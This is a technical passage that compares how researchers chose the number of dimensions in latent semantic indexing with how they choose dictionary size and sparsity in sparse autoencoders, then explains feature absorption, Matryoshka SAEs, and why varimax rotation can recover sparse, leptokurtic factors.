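A simpler explanation is that any method that trades detail against noise will do best at an intermediate number of dimensions, whether or not the source itself has a definite number. We can distinguish the two explanations by changing the texts, the weighting or the test. If the peak measures a property of meaning, it should stay in roughly the same place.

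The best number of dimensions, k, varies widely. Lifchitz, Jhean-Larose and Denhière (2009), in *Effect of Tuned Parameters on a LSA Multiple Choice Questions Answering Model*, used LSA to answer 31 questions from a French school biology course, each with three possible answers. They built spaces from four small collections of 149 to 425 paragraphs and tried every possible k. The best values were 14 and 13 for two collections from a school textbook, and 5 for both collections from a private course. At these values, LSA answered between 22 and 27 questions correctly, compared with 13 to 18 without reduction.

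The exact values are unreliable because there were so few questions and the other settings were tuned on the same ones, but they are far from 300. One could defend Landauer and Dumais by arguing that a biology course has fewer dimensions of meaning than an encyclopedia. Lifchitz and colleagues do think the private course's repetitive text lowered the best k. They suspect the test also affected it, because 31 questions involve only a few concepts.

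In experiments on four standard collections, Kumar and Srinivas (2009) found that term weighting also "plays a vital role" in how many dimensions one selects (*A Note on the Effect of Term Weighting on Selecting Intrinsic Dimensionality*).

*Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (Bullinaria and Levy, 2007) challenged the need for reduction more directly, using the same encyclopedia and TOEFL questions. Bullinaria and Levy counted which other words occurred within a few words of each word, whereas LSA had counted which articles each word occurred in. They then replaced each count with a measure of how much more often the two words occurred together than chance would predict, and set negative values to zero. Without any reduction in dimensions, these vectors answered 58 of the 80 questions correctly (72.5%) before correcting for guessing, compared with about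 30 for the unreduced LSA matrix and 51.5 for LSA at its best. LSA therefore needed the reduction to a few hundred dimensions because of how it counted and weighted words, not because the encyclopedia's word statistics required it.

With a larger collection of about 90 million words, the score rose to 85%. Bullinaria and Levy also varied the number of context words, starting with the most common. When they compared vectors by cosine, the TOEFL score kept improving until they had about 10,000 context words. When they used straight-line distance on the same vectors, it peaked at around 1,000 and then fell sharply. Changing only the measure of distance can therefore move a peak tenfold, although these peaks are in the number of context words, not the number of SVD factors, k.

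### Dropping the largest factors

In their 2012 sequel, Bullinaria and Levy added SVD. They used about two billion words from British websites and four tests of word meaning, including TOEFL. Scores peaked at several thousand factors, with no sign of the large peak at several hundred.

They then tried removing the first 100 factors, which had the largest singular values, and scores on all four tests improved. The words that contributed most to the first factor were "ed", "thomas", "james", "dr", "john" and "mr". People's names vary a lot from one context to another, so they account for much of the variance, but they are little help in picking a synonym from four words. Choosing factors by variance would have kept these ahead of all the others. They might well be worth keeping for a different task, such as finding people in news articles.

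The best number of factors also depended on the amount of text. On the full collection, about 5,000 factors worked well across the tests. When Bullinaria and Levy divided it into twelve parts of about 165 million words each, the best numbers were between about 600 and 1,600, depending on the test and the other settings. We would expect this if the best k is a compromise between keeping information and excluding noise, since more text makes the smaller factors more reliable and so more worth keeping. Meaning may have a fixed but very large number of dimensions, only some of which can be found in small samples, but even then the peak at 300 was not a measurement of that number.

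The best k can also depend on the rest of the search system. Moulding, Kontostathis and Spiteri describe a compromise between LSI and word matching that needs only ten factors. Ten factors alone did badly on MED, but in the compromise they don't have to match exact words.

### A setting to tune

People who built LSI systems tuned k, the number of dimensions, for each task, and the evidence supports this. A few hundred was a reasonable first guess for large collections of ordinary documents, and Bradford used 300 when comparing how fast computers could build an index. His paper *An empirical study of required dimensionality for large-scale latent semantic indexing applications* (2008) examined how many dimensions large collections need. But after 20 years of projects, he still recommended choosing k with a test set that represented the application.

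One of Bradford's tests used 250 pairs of words with a known real-world connection. Each pair scored 1 if one word was the closest to the other, 1/2 if it was the second closest, 1/3 if it was the third, and so on. Bradford found that simple measures like this agreed well with both performance in the application and people's judgments.

A setting tuned on one test can do poorly on others. Bullinaria and Levy reached 100% on TOEFL with two methods. One kept 5,000 factors but shrank the largest, and the other discarded the first 660 and used the next 4,000. The first method also worked well on their other three tests, while the second was far from the best on them. They suggested choosing the settings on those three tests and only then running TOEFL. This led them to the first method, which scored 100% on the full collection and 97.5% after they removed common function words such as "the" and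 "of", though they warned that such good results might be partly luck.

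## Dictionary size and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

An LSI user chooses one number, k (the number of dimensions to keep), while someone training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses two, the dictionary size (the total number of latents) and L0 (the average number of latents active on one input). An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 reconstructs each activation from about 40 directions, which can be different for every token. Raising either the dictionary size or L0 usually makes the reconstruction more accurate.

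### How researchers set the two numbers

Researchers fix the dictionary size before training, often as a simple multiple of the number of activation dimensions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, uses a multiple of four.

TopK sets L0 directly, but it gives every input the same number of active latents, however much or little the input contains. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this is why some researchers prefer BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs and so fixes only the average. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, the researcher has to search for a penalty weight that gives the desired L0. In the robot research, the target was about 50 active latents for one model and about 80 for part of another, where each layer needed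 its own penalty weight because a single weight gave very different sparsity at different layers.

Researchers usually compare settings by plotting reconstruction error against L0 for a series of SAEs. They consider one design better than another if it has less error at every L0. Gao and colleagues found that the error of their TopK autoencoders follows scaling laws, formulas that relate error to dictionary size and sparsity. After training a few small autoencoders, researchers can use such a formula to predict a larger one's error before training it.

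Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Four of them show the usual pattern:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 31% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 23% |
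| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 17% |

Each fourfold increase in dictionary size reduces the error by less than the last, but the error keeps falling, reaching 1.14 at 98,304 latents. These figures therefore don't show what size to stop at. LSI users had the same difficulty deciding how many singular values to keep, so they tested retrieval instead.

Bricken and colleagues looked for an equally simple test for SAEs but did not find a satisfactory one. They tried adding up the information in the autoencoder and the data, but the total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it sometimes favoured runs with hundreds of latents active at once. They eventually combined several checks, including reading latents by hand and measuring how often each was active.

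### When the wrong dictionary fits better

Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error can mean choosing the wrong dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with artificial data made by adding up known features, so that an SAE's features could be checked against the true ones. There were 50 features, some tending to occur together and others tending not to, with 11 present on average. The paper compares two SAEs with an L0 of 5, one trained in the normal way and the other built by hand from the true feature directions. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the one with the correct directions had 4.88.

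For example, suppose features A and B have orthogonal directions a and b of length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. B is present on 30% of the inputs without A and 50% of the inputs with A, and L0 is too low to leave a latent for B. The constant vector in the decoder can add 0.3b to every reconstruction, which is the best guess for B's contribution when A is absent. When A is present, the best guess is 0.5b, so the error is lower if A's latent points along a + 0.2b instead of a. If B were present on only 10% of the inputs with A, the best direction would be a − 0.2b. The best direction is a itself only if the two features are independent.

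Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw both kinds of mixing in a smaller experiment with five features, two of them present on average. Lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 caused the mixing, even though training started from the correct solution. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error, so training moves away from that dictionary. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter this way.

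Setting L0 too high also did damage, because the autoencoder could then reconstruct the data in other ways that mixed features together. But with 50 features, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while all of them were wrong to some degree at an L0 of 5. Starting training at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 recovered the true features, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 did not. When the right L0 is unknown, it seems safer to guess too high than too low.

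### Feature splitting

Changing the dictionary size causes a different problem, because one latent in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 latents on the same small language model. The smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the larger one, three latents covered the same strings between them. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

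The letter and digit latents predicted mostly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave low weight to another digit. This is probably because the tokenizer normally merges two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token.

Splitting can be informative, since few people would have guessed that such a small model distinguished kinds of base64. But it has no counterpart in LSI, where adding factors leaves the existing ones unchanged. The larger dictionary no longer has a general base64 latent. A user can still recover the category by combining the three latents, if those three cover all of it.

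### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a kind of splitting called absorption, which leaves an apparently general latent in place but with gaps in it. Absorption results from the sparsity penalty.

Let feature A be "starts with S" and feature B be "is the word *short*". A is always present when B is, but it often occurs without B. As before, their directions a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. An activation with both features is a + b.

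A faithful SAE has a latent for each direction. To rebuild a + b it uses both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Now replace the second latent's direction with (a + b)/√2, which also has length 1. At strength √2, this latent rebuilds the activation by itself:

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}=a+b$$

The latent for A must now be off when B is present, or the reconstruction would include a twice.

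| Features present | Faithful code | L1 cost | Absorbing code | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | a at 1 | 1 | a at 1 | 1 |
| A and B | a at 1, b at 1 | 2 | (a + b)/√2 at √2 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbing code has a lower sparsity penalty whenever B is present. The SAE's encoder can easily produce the absorbing code. If the encoder direction for A's latent is a − b, the latent's value is 1 when the input is a, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the input is a + b.

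Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the second latent's direction is proportional to b + δa, then A's latent has only to supply the remaining (1 − δ)a, and the total cost on a + b is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The figure of √2 assumes that directions have length 1. Researchers usually impose this length on SAEs that have an L1 penalty, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the weights smaller. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the merged direction can grow, and the penalty falls to 1. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still lowers their error by freeing one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a simulation with BatchTopK.

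A hierarchy between features causes an SAE latent to miss some cases of the general feature it tracks. In a simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever both were present. When the specific feature also occurred by itself 5% of the time, the general latent only weakened when both were present, from 1 to about 0.67.

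Someone who looked at the inputs that most activated A's latent would see words like "sun" and "seven" and label it "starts with S", but couldn't tell from the list that "short" was missing.

### Measuring absorption in a language model

First letters are a convenient test because they are easy to check. Chanin and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from correct answers, to predict the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for matching latents in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

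One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). But it did not activate on "short", and a latent for variants of that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

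The language model was using that contribution. Setting this latent to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

To measure how common absorption was, they took the words whose first letter the probe got right. They counted a word as a case of absorption if every main latent for the letter was off and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the answer. This probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakened. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

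First letters are an unusual kind of feature, and the rates may differ for topics or emotions. But the derivation applies to any general feature with special cases, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example with a more meaningful category. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. More recent tests also go beyond spelling. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

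### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides up the latents of a smaller one, which would make the smaller one coarse but complete. They used "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. The error rises when the smaller SAE already had that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice, so such a latent can only replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

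They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was considerably worse at reconstructing activations where that latent was active, so smaller dictionaries miss some features altogether.

Many of the other latents were finer versions of ones in the smaller dictionary, as expected from splitting. But some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination and use only one for the blue square. The L1 penalty falls from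 2 to √2, as in absorption, although here neither feature implies the other.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a "meta-SAE", a second SAE that they trained on the dictionary directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the original 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

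The breakdowns are approximate, since the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. It also has its own sparsity constraint, so the parts it finds may be combinations too. The experiment shows that many latents in a large dictionary can be broken down further, but not that the process ends in a set of basic units.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to provide them, because small dictionaries leave out features and large ones combine them. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the training objective encourages combining features, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop at larger sizes.

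### Restoring an order by size

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that a large dictionary contains smaller ones that also work. They called the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. It puts its latents in a fixed order and has to rebuild each activation several times, using more of them each time. Leaving out a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

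$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m_i}\rVert_2^2$$

where x̂ with the subscript 1:mᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. In their main experiment the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The extra reconstructions penalise absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. On the word "short", the smallest reconstruction cannot use the later latent. Its squared error is 1 if the general latent is on, because it misses only b, and 2 if the general latent is off, because it misses both a and b. Turning the general latent off therefore adds 1 to the loss for every reconstruction that excludes the "short" latent. As a result, early latents tend to stay general, and later ones can specialise without absorbing the general features.

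Bussmann and colleagues compared this with ordinary BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts. On almost all the measures, they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. Their main drawbacks were the slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time, which seem worthwhile for anyone who wants to interpret individual latents.

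Matryoshka training has to compromise between a good small dictionary and a good large one, because the best small sparse dictionary is not generally part of the best large one. LSI needed no such compromise because its solutions nest automatically. Matryoshka training also produces a coarser order than LSI, with five levels chosen by the researchers and little meaning to the order within a level.

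The order also does not carry over from one SAE to another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same general latents in another run or at another L0. For SAEs with an L0 of 32 on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an agreement score between runs of 0.67 for Matryoshka and 0.90 for TopK.

### Is there a correct L0?

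Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that L0, unlike dictionary size in Leask and colleagues' account, has a correct value for a given SAE and its training data, and that most SAEs in use have an L0 below that value. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, they looked for the correct L0 by measuring how similar an SAE's dictionary directions are to one another on average. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more alike. On the artificial data with 11 features present on average, similarity was lowest at an L0 of 11.

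They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also performed best at an L0 of around 200 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that limited a simple classifier to a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence that there is one correct value. In one layer of Gemma, similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. They also suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents were active too often and others not often enough. If so, no single average L0 would suit all the latents.

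The best L0 also seems to depend on the test. Chanin and colleagues studied the same language model using first letters and found the best matches between latents and letters at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the best value varied by letter. When they used latents to change which letter the model gave, an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best. These SAEs differed in design and training from the ones that did best near 200, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. Still, there is a precedent in LSI, whose peak near 300 dimensions seemed to be a fact about language until people changed the texts and the task.

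### Tuning both numbers for a purpose

In 2026, researchers have mostly chosen dictionary size and L0 (the number of latents active per input) by trying several values and looking at more than one measure. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), which studies networks that represent images, tries 20 combinations of the two. Reconstruction hardly improved beyond 2,048 latents, but the researchers chose 4,096, with 32 active, because they wanted local latents and those in larger dictionaries responded to smaller areas of the image. At that dictionary size, some latents were never active once L0 was reduced to 16 or lower.

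*D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, likewise recommends looking at several measures for each layer, since SAEs with better reconstructions did not always use more of their dictionaries. It also warns that L0 can drift. The researchers aimed for a common L0 range in short pilot runs, but the fully trained SAEs differed in sparsity, which makes it harder to compare designs fairly.

The choice of L0 can also depend on how SAEs are evaluated. When He and colleagues raised L0 from 80 to 160 in SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the share of variance explained hardly changed. But when they replaced the language model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the higher L0 generally preserved the model's performance better. Larger dictionaries did not always help. On the outputs of attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved performance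 less consistently than those with 16,000. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons but did not test this.

In LSI, the right number of dimensions depends on the purpose, and there is fairly strong evidence that the same is true of dictionary size in sparse autoencoders. A small dictionary may be enough to find broad categories, but finding a rare and specific feature may require a very large one. The right L0 probably depends on the purpose too, although some values are too low for almost any purpose.

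The choice matters more for SAEs than it did for LSI, because changing the dictionary size or L0 means training the SAE again and getting different latents. The old labels may no longer fit, and conclusions about what the language model represents may no longer hold. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 with a dictionary of 512 latents, but more than one with a dictionary of 4,096 trained on the same language model. Anyone who reports a latent should therefore give the dictionary size and L0, and preferably check whether the latent also appears at another setting.

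## Why the axes of a factorisation need an extra assumption

A label for a factor means little without a reason for placing the factor's axis where it is. Rotating the axes in LSI does not change the ranking of documents, so LSI needed no such reason and gave none. People who use SAEs need one because they inspect latents one at a time. Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1930s, and their main answer was to look for axes along which most of the weights are zero.

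### Why the fit cannot choose the axes

Let TSD′ be the matrix that LSI rebuilds from k factors, and let R be any k × k orthogonal matrix, meaning that RR′ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by R turns or reflects the axes but keeps them at right angles. Putting RR′ in the middle of the product changes nothing, so

$$TSD' = TS(RR')D' = (TSR)(DR)'$$

The columns of TSR are new directions over the words, and the rows of DR are new weights for the documents. Together they rebuild exactly the same matrix, with exactly the same errors. The similarities between documents stay the same too. LSI compares documents using the rows of DS, and after rotation their dot products are

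$$(DSR)(DSR)' = DS(RR')SD' = DS^2D'$$

which is what they were before. Reconstruction error therefore can't favour one rotation over another, and neither can any retrieval test based on these similarities.

With two factors, a single angle determines the rotation. In the toy table of sea words and tree words, turning the SVD's two mixed directions by about 16° gives the hand-picked pair. With k factors there are k(k − 1)/2 angles to choose, or 44,850 for a space of 300 dimensions. If the axes need not be at right angles, there are even more choices, because TSD′ = (TSM)(M⁻¹D′) for any invertible matrix M. Factor analysts call this an oblique rotation and use it to allow correlated factors.

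Running an SVD twice on the same table gives the same factors because the SVD has extra rules that fix the axes. The first axis accounts for as much of the table as possible, and each later axis accounts for as much as possible of what remains while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Deerwester and colleagues note that the decomposition is unique apart from order and sign, which is true as long as no two singular values are equal. But the rules that fix the axes have nothing to do with meaning. According to Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017), factor analysis also starts from constraints chosen for mathematical convenience, and the unrotated factors are "seldom interpretable".

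### Two overlapping topics

Suppose a collection has 250 documents, of which 50 are about sport and 50 are about law. Ten of these are about both, and 160 documents are about neither. Each topic has its own vocabulary, so the two topics' directions over the words are at right angles, and a document has strength 1 on each topic it covers. Adding up the products of the strengths over all the documents gives 50 for each topic with itself and 10 for sport with law. Divided by 50, that is

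$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The SVD's axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it scales without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.2, 1.2), and by (1, −1) gives (0.8, −0.8). The first factor is "sport and law", with an eigenvalue of 1.2, and the second is "sport minus law", with an eigenvalue of 0.8. Neither factor is a single topic, even though most of the documents about sport or law cover only one of those topics.

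| Documents | Number | Weights along the topics | Weights along the SVD's axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport only | 40 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Law only | 40 | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Both | 10 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Neither | 160 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The SVD returns the mixture because an axis between the topics accounts for 1.2, while an axis along either topic would account for only 1. Reducing the overlap to 0.01 changes the eigenvalues to 1.01 and 0.99, but the axes still lie exactly halfway between the topics. With no overlap at all, the matrix is the identity and every direction is an eigenvector, so any rotation of the axes is equally valid.

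When two eigenvalues are this close, a small change in the collection can rotate the axes a lot. With an overlap of 0.01, changing the diagonal entries from 1 and 1 to 1.02 and 0.98 moves the first axis from 45° to about 13° from the sport direction. The SVD axes come close to the topics if one topic is much more common than the other. With 100 documents about sport instead of 50, and still ten about both topics, the first axis is only 11° from sport. How closely an SVD factor matches a topic therefore depends on the relative sizes of the topics and their overlap.

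### Simple structure and varimax

In the table, 100 of the weights along the topics are nonzero, compared with 170 along the SVD's axes. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing axes by this kind of sparsity, which he called simple structure. He worked with mental tests and hoped each factor would stand for a "scientifically meaningful category". For example, an exam with language and mathematics questions might have one factor on which only the language questions had large weights and another on which only the mathematics questions did.

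*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes Thurstone's surprise that such a plausible idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". His rules required at least one zero in each row of weights. For any two factors, many rows should have zeros on both, several should have a zero on only one, and few should have large weights on both. On a plot of the two factors, most of the points then lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks", which show where the axes should go. Thurstone inspected a plot for every pair of factors before he interpreted any of them. If the points filled a circle evenly, he said, no placement of the axes was convincing.

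Thurstone rotated his factors by hand and couldn't prove that a solution was the only sparse one. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula that lets a computer choose the rotation. Let u_{iℓ} be the weight of item i on factor ℓ after rotation. Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

$$v=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{i\ell}^4-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right]$$

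The part in square brackets is the variance of the squared weights on one factor. It is large when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero.

A single item with two weights shows why fourth powers reward sparsity. Rotation doesn't change the item's distance from the origin, so suppose that x₁² + x₂² = 1. Then

$$x_1^4+x_2^4=1-2x_1^2x_2^2$$

which is 1 if the item lies on an axis and only ½ if it lies halfway between the two. Varimax adds up such preferences over all the items. For the weights in the table, v is 0.32 along the topics and 0.24 along the SVD's axes, and no other rotation beats the topics.

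Varimax always returns a rotation, even when the data have no structure. Its popularity shows that people often find rotated factors easier to read, but a sparse description could be easier to read without describing the process that produced the data any more accurately.

### Why Gaussian factors have no natural axes

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin gave the statisticians' objection its sharpest form in a 1956 result about Gaussian factors. In the standard model, a data vector is x = Λz + e, where z holds independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, the columns of Λ are the factors' directions, and e is independent Gaussian noise with covariance Ψ. The covariance of x is then ΛΛ′ + Ψ. Replacing Λ with ΛR, where R is any rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged, because (ΛR)(ΛR)′ = ΛRR′Λ′ = ΛΛ′.

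A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. The original and rotated factors therefore predict exactly the same data, and we could not distinguish them even with an infinite sample. This is much worse than the ambiguity in LSI's fit, where a different criterion, such as sparsity, might still find the right axes, because no criterion can find them if the factors are Gaussian.

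Rohe and Zeng's reply starts from a theorem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1860 in his work on gases. It states that independent variables have a rotationally symmetric joint distribution only if they are Gaussian. A short argument shows why, at least for two variables with smooth, positive densities f and g. If the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, then

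$$\log f(a)+\log g(b)=H(a^2+b^2)$$

for some function H. Setting b to zero, and then a, shows that H(s) + H(t) = H(s + t) + H(0) for all positive s and t. Only a straight line does this, so log f(a) must be a constant minus a multiple of a², which is the logarithm of a Gaussian density.

Anderson and Rubin's result therefore depends on the factors being Gaussian, which is an exceptional case. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data still contain some information about their axes, and the question is whether varimax can find it.

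### Kurtosis and sparsity

The relevant trace is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance:

$$\kappa=\frac{E(X-\mu)^4}{\left(E(X-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Every Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. Variables with higher kurtosis are called leptokurtic and usually have more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance.

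Suppose the true factors are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ. A proposed axis mixes them with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, calculate the average fourth power along this axis as

$$3+(\kappa-3)\sum_j a_j^4$$

The sum is 1 if the axis matches a single factor, and smaller if it mixes several. When κ is above 3, the fourth power is therefore highest along the true axes, and varimax selects them. With two factors and κ = 9, the fourth power is 9 along a true axis and 6 halfway between the two axes. When κ is exactly 3, the fourth power is the same in all directions. When κ is below 3, varimax selects the wrong axes. For two factors spread evenly over an interval, κ is 1.8, and the fourth power rises from 1.8 along a true axis to 2.4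 halfway between the two axes.

Rohe and Zeng proved that any variable that is zero with a probability above 5/6 (but below 1) is leptokurtic, provided its fourth moment is finite. To see why, take a variable with mean zero that is nonzero with probability p, and call its nonzero values W. Its average fourth power is pE(W⁴), which is at least p(E(W²))², and its squared variance is p²(E(W²))². The kurtosis is therefore at least 1/p, which exceeds 3 if the variable is zero more than two-thirds of the time. Allowing any mean raises the threshold to 5/6, or about 83%. For variables that are always 0 or 1, a later version of the paper, Rohe and Zeng (2022), gives a threshold of about 79%.

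The topics in the sport and law example are each absent from 80% of the documents, so they just meet the condition. They are also independent, since 4% of the documents cover both, which is 20% of 20%. Subtracting each topic's average strength removes the overlap and gives PCA two equal eigenvalues, so it can't determine the axes. Varimax can still pick out the topics, but only by a small margin, because the average fourth power is 3.25 along the topics and 3.125 halfway between them.

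Thurstone's preference for zeros has a statistical justification if the real factors are independent and rarely present, because looking for sparse axes is then a way to estimate the directions of those factors.

### Newspaper articles and academic journals

To show this on real text, Rohe and Zeng used a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, with a 1 wherever an article contained a word. They rescaled the table to allow for long articles and common words, subtracted averages, and computed 50 principal components. They dropped the twelve that mostly reflected a few unusual articles. The singular values of the remaining 38 had a gap after the eighth, and Rohe and Zeng rotated the first eight components with varimax.

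When Rohe and Zeng plotted pairs of the original components, the points formed streaks at odd angles to the axes, and after rotation the streaks lay along the axes. Gaussian factors would have given round clouds, so the articles seem to have directions worth finding. To keep the plots readable, though, they sampled only 5,000 articles and were more likely to pick those with larger weights, which makes streaks easier to see. The plots also can't show whether a streak corresponds to a subject that a reader would recognise.

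Their 2022 version has a better test of that, using citations among 22,688 academic journals instead of newspaper articles. The factors came only from the citations, so the words in the journals' titles could serve as a separate check. With ten factors, the words most closely associated with one factor were "medicine", "surgery" and "clinical", another factor's words included "geology", "earth" and "planetary", and the other eight also matched recognisable fields. With 100 factors, the plots still had streaks even in the last few components, although most analysts would have stopped at 50 or earlier based on the singular values.

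The journals also illustrate a drawback of rotation. An unrotated SVD keeps its existing factors when the user adds more, but varimax chooses all the axes together, so adding factors can change the old ones. With ten factors, the *Annals of Probability* had its largest weight on the mathematics factor. With 50, it joined several statistics journals in a factor for probability and statistics, and with 100, that factor split in two. SAE latents split in a similar way as the dictionary grows. Some of this splitting may therefore come from the search for sparse axes rather than from anything peculiar to neural networks.

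### What the theorem assumes

In their main theorem, Rohe and Zeng prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers each item's true factor weights as the table grows, apart from the order and signs of the factors. They assume that the items are independent draws from the same distribution, and that within each item the factors are independent of one another and leptokurtic. The number of factors must stay fixed as the table grows and can't exceed the number of dimensions. They also limit how often the factors and the noise can take extreme values.

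Independence is a demanding condition for text. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known topic model, each document's topic shares add up to 1, so a larger share of one topic leaves less for the others. Rohe and Zeng change the model so that document lengths vary according to a suitable gamma distribution, which makes the total amounts of each topic independent even though the shares are not. This is a neat solution, but the distribution was not chosen to match real documents.

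Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the method to work. Varimax often works with correlated factors because it rotates principal components, from which the correlations have been removed. Removing them leaves the streaks in place, but the streaks may no longer be quite at right angles. Kaiser thought the resulting error was small. In 40 or 50 studies, his factors had an average correlation of .99 with those from a more elaborate procedure designed to correct the error. The correction therefore made little difference, but this doesn't show that either set of factors was right.

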